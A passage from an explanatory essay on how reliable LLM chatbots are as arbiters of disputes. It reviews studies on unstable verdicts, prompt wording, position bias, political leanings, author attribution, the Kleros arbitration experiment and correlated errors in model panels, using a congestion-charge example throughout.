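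*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on 500 disputes based on American appeals cases in which the judges had disagreed. Each model was asked who should win 20 times per dispute, at a temperature of zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the disputes, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These figures are higher than the share of runs that differed from a model's majority answer, partly because a dispute counts even if only one run in 20 differed.

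A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposing rulings from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The rulings differed because they gave the arguments different weight. In one free-speech case, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the answer varied between runs. The congestion-charge dispute could depend on a similar judgment about how much evidence is enough, so these cases are probably a better guide to it than the admission test, despite the age of the models.

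### Does removing the randomness make verdicts better?

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each on several judging tasks. On the task of picking the better of two conversations, the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

On another task, the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source article. The researchers scored each model against human labels using balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries.

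| Model | Single run, average | Majority of three runs | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Switching off the randomness lowered agreement with people for all three models, and Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that making models more consistent makes them perform worse. But the losses are only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no larger than the typical variation between single runs. Other work doesn't show that a temperature of zero is generally worse either. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 60% of the combinations of model, document length and hardware were most accurate at zero.

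Voting gives a clearer gain of 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run. At a temperature of zero, the model follows one line of reasoning, which may not lead to the verdict it would reach most often. Several random runs sample different lines of reasoning, and readers can also see from the split in verdicts when a dispute is close.

### The arithmetic of rerolls

If a share *m* of runs on a dispute give the minority verdict and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one minority verdict in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. A claimant who keeps asking until the minority verdict appears needs 1/*m* runs on average.

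| Minority share | Contrary verdict within 5 runs | Within 14 runs | Average runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% (Yagubyan's stable questions) | 14% | 34% | 34 |
| 5% | 23% | 51% | 20 |
| 13.6% (Yagubyan's average) | 52% | 87% | 7 |
| 23.6% (Yagubyan's unstable questions) | 74% | 98% | 4 |

With a minority share of 13.6%, five runs are more likely than not to produce a contrary verdict. At 5% it takes fourteen.

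The 52% applies to a single dispute with a minority share of exactly 13.6%. In a mix of stable and unstable questions like Yagubyan's, the chance for a randomly chosen question is about 45% at most, because extra runs rarely change the verdict on the stable ones. Rerunning the question helps a claimant most on unstable questions, where the arbiter's verdict is the weakest evidence.

Suppose an arbiter rules against the congestion-charge claimant in 86.4% of runs. A claimant who makes up to five attempts and stops at the first win has a 52% chance of getting a favourable verdict to screenshot. If the claimant instead commits to five runs and reports them all, the chance that most are favourable is 2%.

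Disclosing the number of attempts does not fully solve the problem if the claimant stopped at the first win. Some claimants will win on the first run and truthfully report one favourable run out of one, while others will report one out of two, one out of three, and so on. If each run is favourable with probability *p*, the average share they report is −*p* ln *p*/(1 − *p*). Here *p* is 13.6%, so the average reported share is 31%.

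If the number of runs is fixed in advance and every result is reported, the average share is exactly 13.6%. A single report of five runs can still be misleading by chance, but the claimant no longer gains from choosing when to stop.

The number of runs a majority vote needs depends on how evenly the arbiter's verdicts split. If 10% of runs give the less common verdict, a majority vote of eleven runs almost always matches the arbiter's usual verdict. If 40% do, it matches only 75% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 runs. Eleven runs, the average in Yagubyan, are therefore too few for the most evenly split disputes.

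### Errors that repeat

A majority vote gives the arbiter's usual verdict, which may be wrong. If an arbiter gets a dispute right in 40% of runs, the majority verdict from eleven runs has only a 25% chance of being right. If it is wrong in every run, its minority share is zero and it looks perfectly reliable.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions and called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all gave the same wrong answer as the temperature-zero reply. Larger models made far fewer other errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A method that looks for disagreement between samples detected self-consistent errors about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse.

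Reasoning before answering can make errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two sizes of the same open model, with reasoning on and off, on five question sets. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on hard science questions, the chance rose from 65% to 77%. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so voting remained about as useful overall.

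Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the models that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly, with a reliability score of 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest tendency to favor an answer because of its position, and was among the three least accurate of 21 models on JudgeBench, a test set with objectively correct answers. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times to 25 of 30 questions about contracts, and four of those 25 answers were wrong.

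The researchers could find these errors because they had answer keys, but nobody has one for the congestion-charge dispute. If the arbiter ruled for the claimant in 50 runs out of 50, readers would know that the screenshot was typical of that configuration, but the model might favour congestion charges whatever the evidence.

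## How much does the verdict depend on how the question is put?

Rerunning a question mostly changes verdicts that were already close, but changing how the question is put can also reverse verdicts that stay the same on every rerun. For example, the four small models described above never changed a verdict on a rerun but reversed many when the order of the two answers was swapped.

Only some rewordings change a question's meaning. "Did the congestion charge reduce traffic deaths?" and "Were there fewer traffic deaths because of the congestion charge?" mean the same thing, so an arbiter that answers yes to one and no to the other has made a mistake. "Did traffic deaths fall after the charge began?" is a different question, and the answer is yes, since the city's figures show a fall from 50 to 42. "Did the charge save lives?" is different again, because the charge might also save lives through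 cleaner air. An arbiter can correctly answer yes to some of these and no to others, and a claimant can then mislead readers by publishing the answer to an easy question as if it settled a hard one.

Researchers can't always be sure which kind of rewording they have made. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) alters only spelling and punctuation, and never adds, removes or reorders content words. Even so, the paper notes that nobody checked every altered text to confirm that it kept its meaning.

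### Wording: the legal experiments

Much of the research on wording comes from law, where a case can depend on what an ordinary reader would take a word to mean. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) describes how Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, began consulting chatbots in 2024. An insurance policy covered "landscaping", and Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT whether that included installing an in-ground trampoline. ChatGPT and Google's Bard both answered yes. The court decided the case on other grounds, but Newsom wrote separately that such answers might help judges. In a later case he asked three chatbots about the phrase "physically restrained", ten times each, and found that the answers differed in detail but had a common core. He was able to compare runs and models this way, but he did not test whether rewording the question changed the answers.

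In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the legal scholar Jonathan Choi had Claude 3.5 rephrase five contract disputes 2,000 times each and measured how the relative probability of the two possible answers changed. Purushothama, Min and colleagues report in *Prompting from the bench* (2026) that Choi found answers to be considerably sensitive to phrasing across several models and several ways of processing their output. They add that some of the rephrasings changed the wording substantially, so part of the variation may come from changes to the question itself.

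Purushothama and colleagues controlled the wording more tightly. They gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios based on real policies, and worded the question about each scenario in nine ways. In some versions, they asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no" or "no or yes". In others, they asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or which of two lettered options was right. In the congestion-charge dispute, equivalent questions would include "Did the charge fail to reduce deaths?" and "Do you disagree that the charge reduced deaths?"

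Models reached the same verdict in all nine forms of the question in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. This result makes the models look worse than they would be in ordinary use, because four of the forms produced two-thirds of the minority verdicts. Three of those four contained "disagree" or "not", and the researchers concede that a question such as "do you disagree that John is not covered?" is hard for people too. Without those four forms, the verdict was still unanimous only 33% of the time.

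The choice of models also matters. Seven of the 15 had no training in following instructions, and three gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question. GPT-4 did much better. It gave the same verdict in all nine wordings on only five scenarios, but in at least seven of the nine on 125 of the 138. The share of its verdicts that differed from its majority verdict on the same scenario works out at 17.7%.

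The researchers compared the models with more than 1,300 native English speakers who had judged the same scenarios. On the plain yes-or-no question, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority human answer 83% of the time, with a cut-off chosen using the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have scored 61%. GPT-4 could also give a high probability to an answer that most people rejected. In one scenario, a sculptor's bathtub cracks and leaks paint through the floor, and the policy covers a sudden flow of water. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people said the policy applied.

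Newer models may be less sensitive to wording. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, who used fewer question forms and found GPT-5 with reasoning relatively robust to rewording. The model's answers still did not track human judgments well, so making a model more consistent does not necessarily bring it closer to human judgment.

### The critics and the replies

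Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that using chatbots to interpret legal texts has two separate problems. There is a *reliability gap*, because irrelevant details change the answer, and an *epistemic gap*, because even a stable answer may not measure what it is supposed to. Always using the same arbitrary wording would make the answers more repeatable, but it would not show that the wording was right.

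Grimmelmann and colleagues' main example is a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the date a spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had asked an early OpenAI model, which gave the word "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%. Grimmelmann and colleagues tried a later OpenAI model and found that its answer depended on how it happened to phrase its sentence. After "the", it was twice as likely to write "first filing" as "second filing". After "the date of the", it was five times as likely to write "second filing" as "first filing".

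Names mattered too. GPT-4 Turbo immediately chose the second filing 18% of the time when "Mark" was paying "Jennie", and 49% of the time when the names were swapped.

An earlier question in the same chat can also affect the verdict. Grimmelmann and colleagues put Newsom's two questions to GPT-3.5, first asking what "landscaping" means and then asking about the trampoline, which it said was not landscaping. They found that small differences in the definition changed the odds of a yes. When the list of examples ended with "or other elements" instead of "or other features", the ratio of yes to no rose by 71%. A congestion-charge claimant who first asks the chatbot what it means for a policy to "work" may therefore change the verdict, even if the definition looks harmless.

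Arbel and Hoffman anticipated part of this critique in *Generative Interpretation* (2023). They accept that the methods need more development and validation, warn readers not to take the probabilities literally, and advise judges to compare several models. Their main defence is that a model only has to do better than the methods courts use now. Judges who rely on their own reading are prone to *false consensus bias*, the tendency to assume that other people understand a text the same way they do.

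There is some evidence for this defence. Purushothama and colleagues cite a study by Martínez in which GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions from past cases. Martínez concludes that models can track public understanding at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues answer that judges should be wary of a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time. That error rate is a good reason not to treat the model's answer as final, but it doesn't justify preferring a court that does no better.

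The advice to compare models is weaker, because models can share a bias that has nothing to do with the dispute. When Grimmelmann and colleagues made the divorce question multiple choice, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet both chose option A more than 90% of the time, regardless of which filing it stood for.

Kieffaber et al. (2025), the makers of an automated arbitrator called Arbitrus, reply differently in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*. They accept Choi's findings in full but argue that the findings don't apply to Arbitrus, which they describe as a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. They report that Arbitrus was perfectly consistent across wordings in a small version of Choi's test, and they treat that test as the defining one for a judge.

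Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that Kieffaber and his co-authors on an earlier paper about Arbitrus have a financial interest in the company that makes it. The argument also has a basic flaw, because a program that always ruled for the claimant would pass the same test. In the earlier paper, the company ran Arbitrus on 100 invented disputes, with briefs written by another model. People checked that the cited authorities existed and that the rulings dealt with every issue, but those checks do not establish that the right side won.

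### Is some of the sensitivity a scoring error?

Hua and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that some of the prompt sensitivity that researchers have measured comes from crude scoring. For example, a program that searches replies for the word "yes" would miss "On balance, the charge helped". If the model answers one wording of the question with a single word and another with a sentence, the program may record a change of verdict where there was none.

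This objection applies most to studies that look only at the probabilities of the first word or two of a reply. In the multiple-choice test by Grimmelmann and colleagues, one version of GPT-3.5 gave options A and B a combined probability of only 12%, so comparing the two ignores most of what the model might have written. Purushothama and colleagues also used first-word probabilities, but they read all 1,242 replies from a large Llama model and found only 14 that might not fit the choices offered. Misread replies therefore can't explain much of that model's inconsistency.

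### The order of the sides

A claimant who pastes both cases into a chatbot has to put one of them first. In April 2026, @LechMazur (2026), the account of Lech Mazur, who builds tests for language models, published results on how much the order matters. Each model compared two lightly edited versions of the same story, then did so again in the opposite order. Where the models named a winner, the median reversal rate was 45%, and GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 66%.

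The stories were nearly identical, so some of these reversals are probably noise. Suppose a model ignores order and prefers one story with probability *q* on every run. Two independent runs then disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 50%. Random variation alone could produce a reversal rate of 45%, but GPT-5.4's 66% implies a real preference for one position. *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) makes the same general point about multiple-choice tests, where a single reshuffling of the answers mixes position bias with other noise.

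Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models in *Judging the Judges* and found that position bias was not just due to chance and depended on the quality gap between the two answers. Mazur's near-identical stories are an extreme case, so a reversal rate of 45% would be too high an estimate for a lopsided dispute. Better models help but do not solve the problem, according to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026).

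Telling the model to be fair doesn't reliably work either. The Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes a test in which an instruction to "avoid any position biases" increased the preference for the second option by more than five percentage points. A better remedy is to ask in both orders and report a draw if the verdicts conflict, which takes one extra run in the congestion-charge dispute.

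### Permission to say "neither"

The question "Who is right, me or my opponent?" leaves out the possibility that the evidence can't settle the matter. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) studied how five models handle questions on which people disagree. They collected ten sets of questions, including political controversies, moral dilemmas and unsolved scientific problems.

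With GPT-4o, they compared open questions with versions that explicitly offered a neutral answer. They also had all five models act as judges, choosing the better of two short written answers, one for each side, with a tie allowed. These are the shares of neutral results for GPT-4o:

| Type of question | Open question | Neutral answer offered | Judging two written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and social controversies | 78% | 94% | 18% |
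| Questions with conflicting evidence online | 31% | 85% | 3% |
| Unsolved questions | 31% | 80% | 2% |
| Moral dilemmas | 30% | 84% | 39% |
| Whether one event caused another | 3% | 22% | 2% |

GPT-4o usually stayed neutral on well-known controversies, even when the prompt didn't offer a neutral option. On most other topics, it usually took a side unless the prompt offered that option.

The congestion-charge dispute is most like the last row, because it is about cause and effect. In one story from that row, a man stops to help an injured stranger and is late to collect his son from school. A neighbour drives the boy home, and a drunk driver hits the car. People disagree about whether the father caused the boy's injuries, but GPT-4o nearly always took a side. The comparison is loose, because the story supplies all the facts and people disagree only about what counts as a cause. In the congestion-charge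 dispute, the facts are also uncertain.

The figures in the last column are low for a different reason. The judging prompt asked which answer was more helpful, accurate and detailed, so a win could just mean better writing. When the researchers replaced the written answers with a bare "yes" and "no", GPT-4o declared a tie on 98% of the political controversies. A claimant who pastes in two essays about the congestion charge and asks which is better is therefore asking the model to compare the essays rather than settle the dispute, and the better essay may argue for a false claim.

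Leaving out a neutral option can push a model towards a side, but including one can also push it towards neutrality. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality is not always the right response to disagreement. But "unclear" is a reasonable verdict on the congestion charge when the only evidence is two yearly totals, and an arbiter should be allowed to give it.

### A winner or a score

Asking a model to score two answers separately, instead of choosing between them, can produce a tie. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a winner on more than 99% of the questions with conflicting evidence online when it compared the two answers directly, but gave them equal scores 60% of the time when it rated each one separately out of ten. Across models and topics, the winning and losing answers were typically about one point apart.

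A screenshot showing a score of "8/10" for the claimant's case gives readers very little information unless it also shows the score for the opponent's case. A yes-or-no verdict leaves out the degree of confidence, since an arbiter may answer "yes" whether it rates the claim 55% or 95% likely.

The design of the scale also affects the ratings. CIP found that scales with named categories tended to produce slightly less lenient ratings of toxicity and sexism. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that the order of the items in a scoring guide can bias the ratings.

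### The role given to the model

The claimant might tell the chatbot to act as an impartial statistician or as a lawyer for the families of crash victims. Some roles already include the conclusion, as in a case Grimmelmann and colleagues describe. The lawyer Adam Unikowsky asked Claude to write as a Supreme Court justice who believed that courts should not hear racial-gerrymandering claims. Unikowsky found the resulting opinion persuasive, but it is not evidence of how Claude would have ruled without that instruction. A claimant could likewise assign the chatbot a role that includes a view on the congestion charge and leave the instruction out of the screenshot.

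Other roles have little effect. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a case from an earlier experiment with human judges. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, the opposite of what the professional judges had done. Posner and Saran tried several times to prompt it to rule more like the human judges, without success. Telling a model "You are an experienced judge" may therefore change the tone of its ruling more than the reasoning.

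### The burden of proof

An arbiter can rule for either side on the same view of the evidence, depending on how much proof the question requires and from whom. Suppose the arbiter starts with no opinion about the congestion charge, sees only the two yearly totals, and ignores other possible causes. The fall of eight deaths is 0.83 standard deviations, so the probability that the underlying death rate fell is about 80%.

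If there is an 80% probability that the charge reduced deaths, the verdict depends on the question. The claimant wins if the question is whether the charge *probably* reduced deaths, but the opponent wins if the claimant has to establish this with 95% confidence. If the question is whether the opponent has proved that the charge did nothing, the claimant wins.

If the prompt doesn't state a standard, the model has to choose one. That seems to have happened in the Kleros cases, where the newer version of Claude required more proof from customers than the older version did under the same written rules. A claimant who wants a clear verdict should state the standard in the question, and readers should check that the published claim uses the same one.

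### The documents supplied

Advocates of using chatbots in law disagree about how much a model should read. Newsom asked about a phrase on its own, while Arbel and Hoffman often supplied the whole contract and were open to adding other evidence. More context can improve a verdict, but it also gives the person choosing the documents more influence over the result.

In the congestion-charge dispute, one extra document could remove almost all of the charge's apparent effect. Suppose a national report shows that traffic deaths fell by 15% in similar cities without a charge. The same fall would have taken this city from 50 deaths to 42.5, so the charge would account for a reduction of half a death instead of eight. An arbiter that never saw the report might rule for the claimant, and one that saw it might rule for the opponent. Both would be reasoning correctly from the evidence they had, and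 rewording the question would not reveal that the report was missing.

### What happens when the choices combine

In their study of "LLM hacking", Baumann and colleagues measured how such choices affect research findings. They took 37 labelling tasks, such as identifying the ideology of a text, from 21 studies and had 18 models produce 13 million labels using several prompts. They then checked whether these labels led to the same conclusions as reference labels, for example on whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

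When a reasonable configuration was picked at random, the smallest models led to a wrong conclusion 50% of the time, compared with about 31% for the best models. The models missed real effects more often than they produced false ones. The error rate was as low as 5% for detecting humour and exceeded 65% for some models classifying ideology or the framing of an issue. It approached 70% when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance.

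Deliberate selection could distort the results far more. By choosing among the models and a handful of paraphrases, a researcher could hide 98.1% of the real effects, reverse the direction of 68.3% of them, and produce the false positives described earlier.

The wording of the prompt had little to do with the average error rate. Prompt choices contributed less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, compared with 21% for the type of task and 8% for the model's performance. It was still easy to get a chosen result. A wording that helps with one hypothesis can hurt with another, so no wording need be much better on average, but someone who sees the results first can pick the one that helps their case. The small average effect also suggests that claimants can't solve the problem just by writing a more careful prompt.

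Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies that used human labels. When researchers used 100 human labels and none from a model, the false positive rate fell to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. The corrections reduced false positives to the intended level, but increased the share of real effects that researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points. Even with 1,000 human labels, the overall error rate was about 20%.

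The congestion-charge claimant can't use these remedies, because nobody can supply a set of correct answers about whether the charge reduced deaths. The claimant can still follow the team's other advice to register the configuration in advance and report every combination tried.

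## What leanings does each model bring, and does a panel cancel them?

If a model favours congestion charges whatever the evidence, asking it fifty times will only show the preference more clearly. Such leanings come from the model's training and the company's hidden instructions, so they differ between models and can change with a new version.

A known leaning makes verdicts that agree with it weaker evidence and verdicts that go against it stronger evidence. Suppose an arbiter leans towards congestion charges, and rules for them in 90% of disputes where the claim in their favour is true and 60% of those where it is false. A favourable verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and moves a reader who was 50% confident in the claim to 60%. An unfavourable verdict has a ratio of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and moves the same reader from 50% to 20%.

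### Political slant

Researchers define political neutrality in different ways, and few of them test how a model rules when it has to choose, which is what matters most here.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, defines neutrality as equal treatment. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), it tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests that approached the same topic from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model had helped both sides with similar depth and evidence. GPT-5 agreed with these grades 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models still applied the rules differently in places, with GPT-5 sometimes passing a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

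OpenAI's standard is objectivity, and its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) penalises a reply for dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's political language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, or refusing without good reason. With GPT-5 as the grader, OpenAI found about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. Most of the remaining bias appeared in replies to emotionally charged questions, and strongly worded liberal questions had the largest effect. An angry question about the congestion charge may therefore get a more slanted answer than a calm one.

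*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a reply as neutral if it wins as much approval as possible from both sides of an issue while keeping the two sides' approval equal. The researchers had 7,434 Americans rate replies on 20 issues, including abortion and gun control, without telling them which model had written each one. The table lists the study's approval scores, which run from 0 to 1, beside Anthropic's scores for mostly earlier models from the same companies.

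| Model family | Even-handedness (Anthropic) | Approval from the conservative side (Stray and colleagues) | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 94–95% | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini | 97% | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT | 89% | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok | 96% | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama | 66% | 0.59 | 0.70 |

GPT and Llama scored as the least neutral on both measures. Grok looks almost perfectly balanced on average, but its replies pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation, so someone with a single dispute could still get a reply that clearly leans one way. When the researchers told GPT to write one short paragraph for each side, approval was nearly equal, at 0.68 and 0.69, but such a reply does not rule for either side. The researchers also deliberately chose disputes about values, and equal approval would be a poor target for a factual question such as whether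 deaths fell.

Other researchers measure political leanings differently. Andrew Hall and two co-authors studied how users perceive models' replies and found that people overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral. In Sweden, researchers compared about 148,000 texts by six models with the parties' positions on 107 issues. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that most models were near the centre, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

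Models differ much more when forced to choose. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a test by Convovo, a research and design studio. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The two agreed in fewer than a tenth of the races.

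OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the interface for software developers, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. A separate audit, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), supports this objection. In that audit, 160 users asked election questions from their own ChatGPT accounts, and only 2 of 576 answers about voting contained an outright recommendation. But a claimant can also use the developer interface or tell the chatbot not to hedge, and the model may then make a very predictable choice even if it almost never volunteers one.

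The same audit found that ChatGPT's answers moved about 0.1 standard deviations towards the user's own party when its memory of past conversations was switched on. The effect is small and the results are preliminary, but they suggest that two people who ask the same question can get answers with different leanings.

Telling a model what "neutral" means may not change its judgments much. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had several models rate encyclopedia articles for neutrality under an eight-part definition, then repeated a sample of the ratings without it. The two ratings were identical in 86% of cases and switched between positive and negative in only about 4%. Either the definition matches how the models already interpreted "neutral", or they largely ignored it.

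### Conventional opinion and persuasive writing

A model can also lean towards whatever most people already accept. The Swedish result is one sign of this, because a country's conventional opinions are at the centre of its politics. Another comes from *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), in which four models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, wrote short statements on 24 controversial topics and then rated how far they agreed with one another's. Average agreement was above 90% for every pairing. On healthcare, all four supported universal access and differed mainly over how to provide it.

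Germani and Spitale conclude that the models converge on "nuanced, broadly agreeable positions". Their design makes some convergence likely, since the models rated the kind of statement that models write. Even so, a claimant with an unpopular but correct claim has reason to worry, because the models may all start from the same conventional view.

A bias toward longer answers is less certain. Researchers have often reported that models prefer the longer of two answers, but Couch (2025), in *Exploring Biases in GPT-4o, Claude, and Qwen2.5 Judgements*, found the opposite in an informal test. Three models compared answers to coding requests, and each chose the longer answer only 15–20% of the time. The best answer usually made one small change, so shorter answers tended to be better. The preference for length is therefore not universal, but this test is weak evidence of how models would judge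 two essays on a congestion charge.

A well-written case may have an advantage regardless of its length, which would help explain why GPT-4o declared so few ties between written answers in the study by Radharapu and colleagues. A chatbot can give a weak argument the structure and citations of an expert report within seconds, and an arbiter that does not check the citations may give the argument too much credit.

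Claimants often use the same model to draft their case and to judge it, which would be a problem if models prefer their own writing. Couch found no such preference, since each model chose its own answer about half the time. Germani and Spitale found slightly higher ratings for a model's own statements in two of their four models. On healthcare, OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own statements an average of 95% and those of xAI's Grok 2 only 88.5%. A simpler explanation than self-preference is that several models agreed less with Grok 2's healthcare statements, including Grok 2 itself, which rated them below everyone else's. A test that used only o3-mini would have missed this.

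### The stated author

Germani and Spitale of the University of Zurich designed their study mainly to test whether a model's judgment of a text depends on who supposedly wrote it. Each of the four models rated all 4,800 statements ten times. One prompt gave no author, and the other nine attributed the statement to an unspecified person, a person from France, China or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models. The statement itself was the same in all ten prompts, and most of the attributions were false.

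Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered all four models' agreement with it. The largest average fall was 6.2 points out of 100, in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini, while Mistral's fall of 4.5 could have been chance. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the author was "a person" to 0% when it was "a person from China".

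DeepSeek's written reasoning shows that it marked the statement down because a Chinese author would be expected to support the Chinese government's position, and this one did not. Grok 2 similarly cut its score for a statement in favour of public healthcare from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American. Both models were judging whether the author would plausibly make the argument, rather than the argument itself. The models are now old, and University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* emphasises a reduction of up to 75%, which is far from typical. For example, attributing text to another language model lowered scores by less than one point on average.

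An arbiter can have good reasons to consider who wrote an argument. If a drivers' lobby wrote the case against the congestion charge, it may have left out unfavourable figures. But the lobby's identity doesn't affect whether a fall from 50 deaths to 42 could be chance. The university advises asking twice, once with the source named and once without. If the verdict changes, the claimant should be able to say why the author's identity matters.

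### The Kleros experiment

The Kleros experiment, published in July 2026, shows how leanings affect real disputes over money. It used 99 complaints from customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. The researchers gave each model the same instructions and decision rules that Kleros had given its human jurors.

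ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 of the 99 cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. Wolters Kluwer, which published the results, reports that Claude's figure was closer to the human jurors'. This doesn't show that Claude was more accurate, because nobody established who should have won.

The researchers then replaced Opus 4.7 with its successor, Opus 4.8. As described earlier, this changed 11 rulings, ten of them in the company's favour. That left the customer with five wins and raised the company's success rate from 86% to 95%. If each change had been equally likely to favour either side, at least ten of the 11 would have favoured the same side only 1.2% of the time.

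The update mattered about as much as switching to a different company's model. Given their totals, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7 must have disagreed on between 11 and 17 cases. A customer who chose Claude over ChatGPT because of ChatGPT's record could have lost most of the benefit at the next update.

According to the written rulings, the change came from the burden of proof. Opus 4.8 required customers to prove their case from the documents submitted, and it read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour. In the disputed card payment described earlier, it reasoned that the money had gone to a legitimate payment processor, which fitted a third-party data breach better than a proven failure by Lemon. The same strictness also led to the one change in a customer's favour.

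A human arbitrator could defend this approach, but it favours the company. The company usually holds the records that would show who authorised a payment, so requiring customers to prove their case from the file rewards a company that submits little. Many legal systems also do the opposite with ambiguous consumer contracts, interpreting them against the business that wrote them. A company that knows how a model handles such questions could name that model as the arbitrator in its terms of service.

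The experiment has two main weaknesses. The researchers report no reruns of either version, so some of the 11 changes may be ordinary variation between runs, although this would not explain their direction. They also belong to Kleros, and one is its founder and chief executive. They recommend panels, which Kleros already sells with human members, and suggest that dozens of models could decide a case together and average out one another's leanings.

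### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It states that if each member of a panel is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward certainty as the panel grows.

If three arbiters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. Five such arbiters reach 83.7%, and nine reach 90.1%.

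Now suppose the models err independently in only half of all disputes. In the other half, they all rely on the same source and give the same verdict, which is right 70% of the time. The nine-member panel is then right only about 80% of the time, and adding members cannot raise that above 85%.

Unanimity loses far more of its value. If nine arbiters with the 70% and 30% rates used earlier all favour the claimant, the likelihood ratio is (7/3)⁹, or about 2,050, when their errors are independent, but 2.47 with the shared errors. A single arbiter's verdict has a ratio of 2.33, so the other eight add almost nothing. The ratio falls because a false claim now wins unanimously about 15% of the time, which would almost never happen with independent errors.

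### How often models make the same mistake

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far real panels fall short of the theorem. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people.

Kohli expressed the result as a number of *effective votes*, meaning how many independent voters would carry the same information. If a panel has *k* members and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, the number is

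*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

A panel of *k* models is worth *k* independent votes if the correlation between them is 0, and one vote if it is 1. The measured average was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/4.13, or 2.18 votes. As *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/*r*, about 2.6 here, so dozens of models this closely correlated would carry less information than three independent ones.

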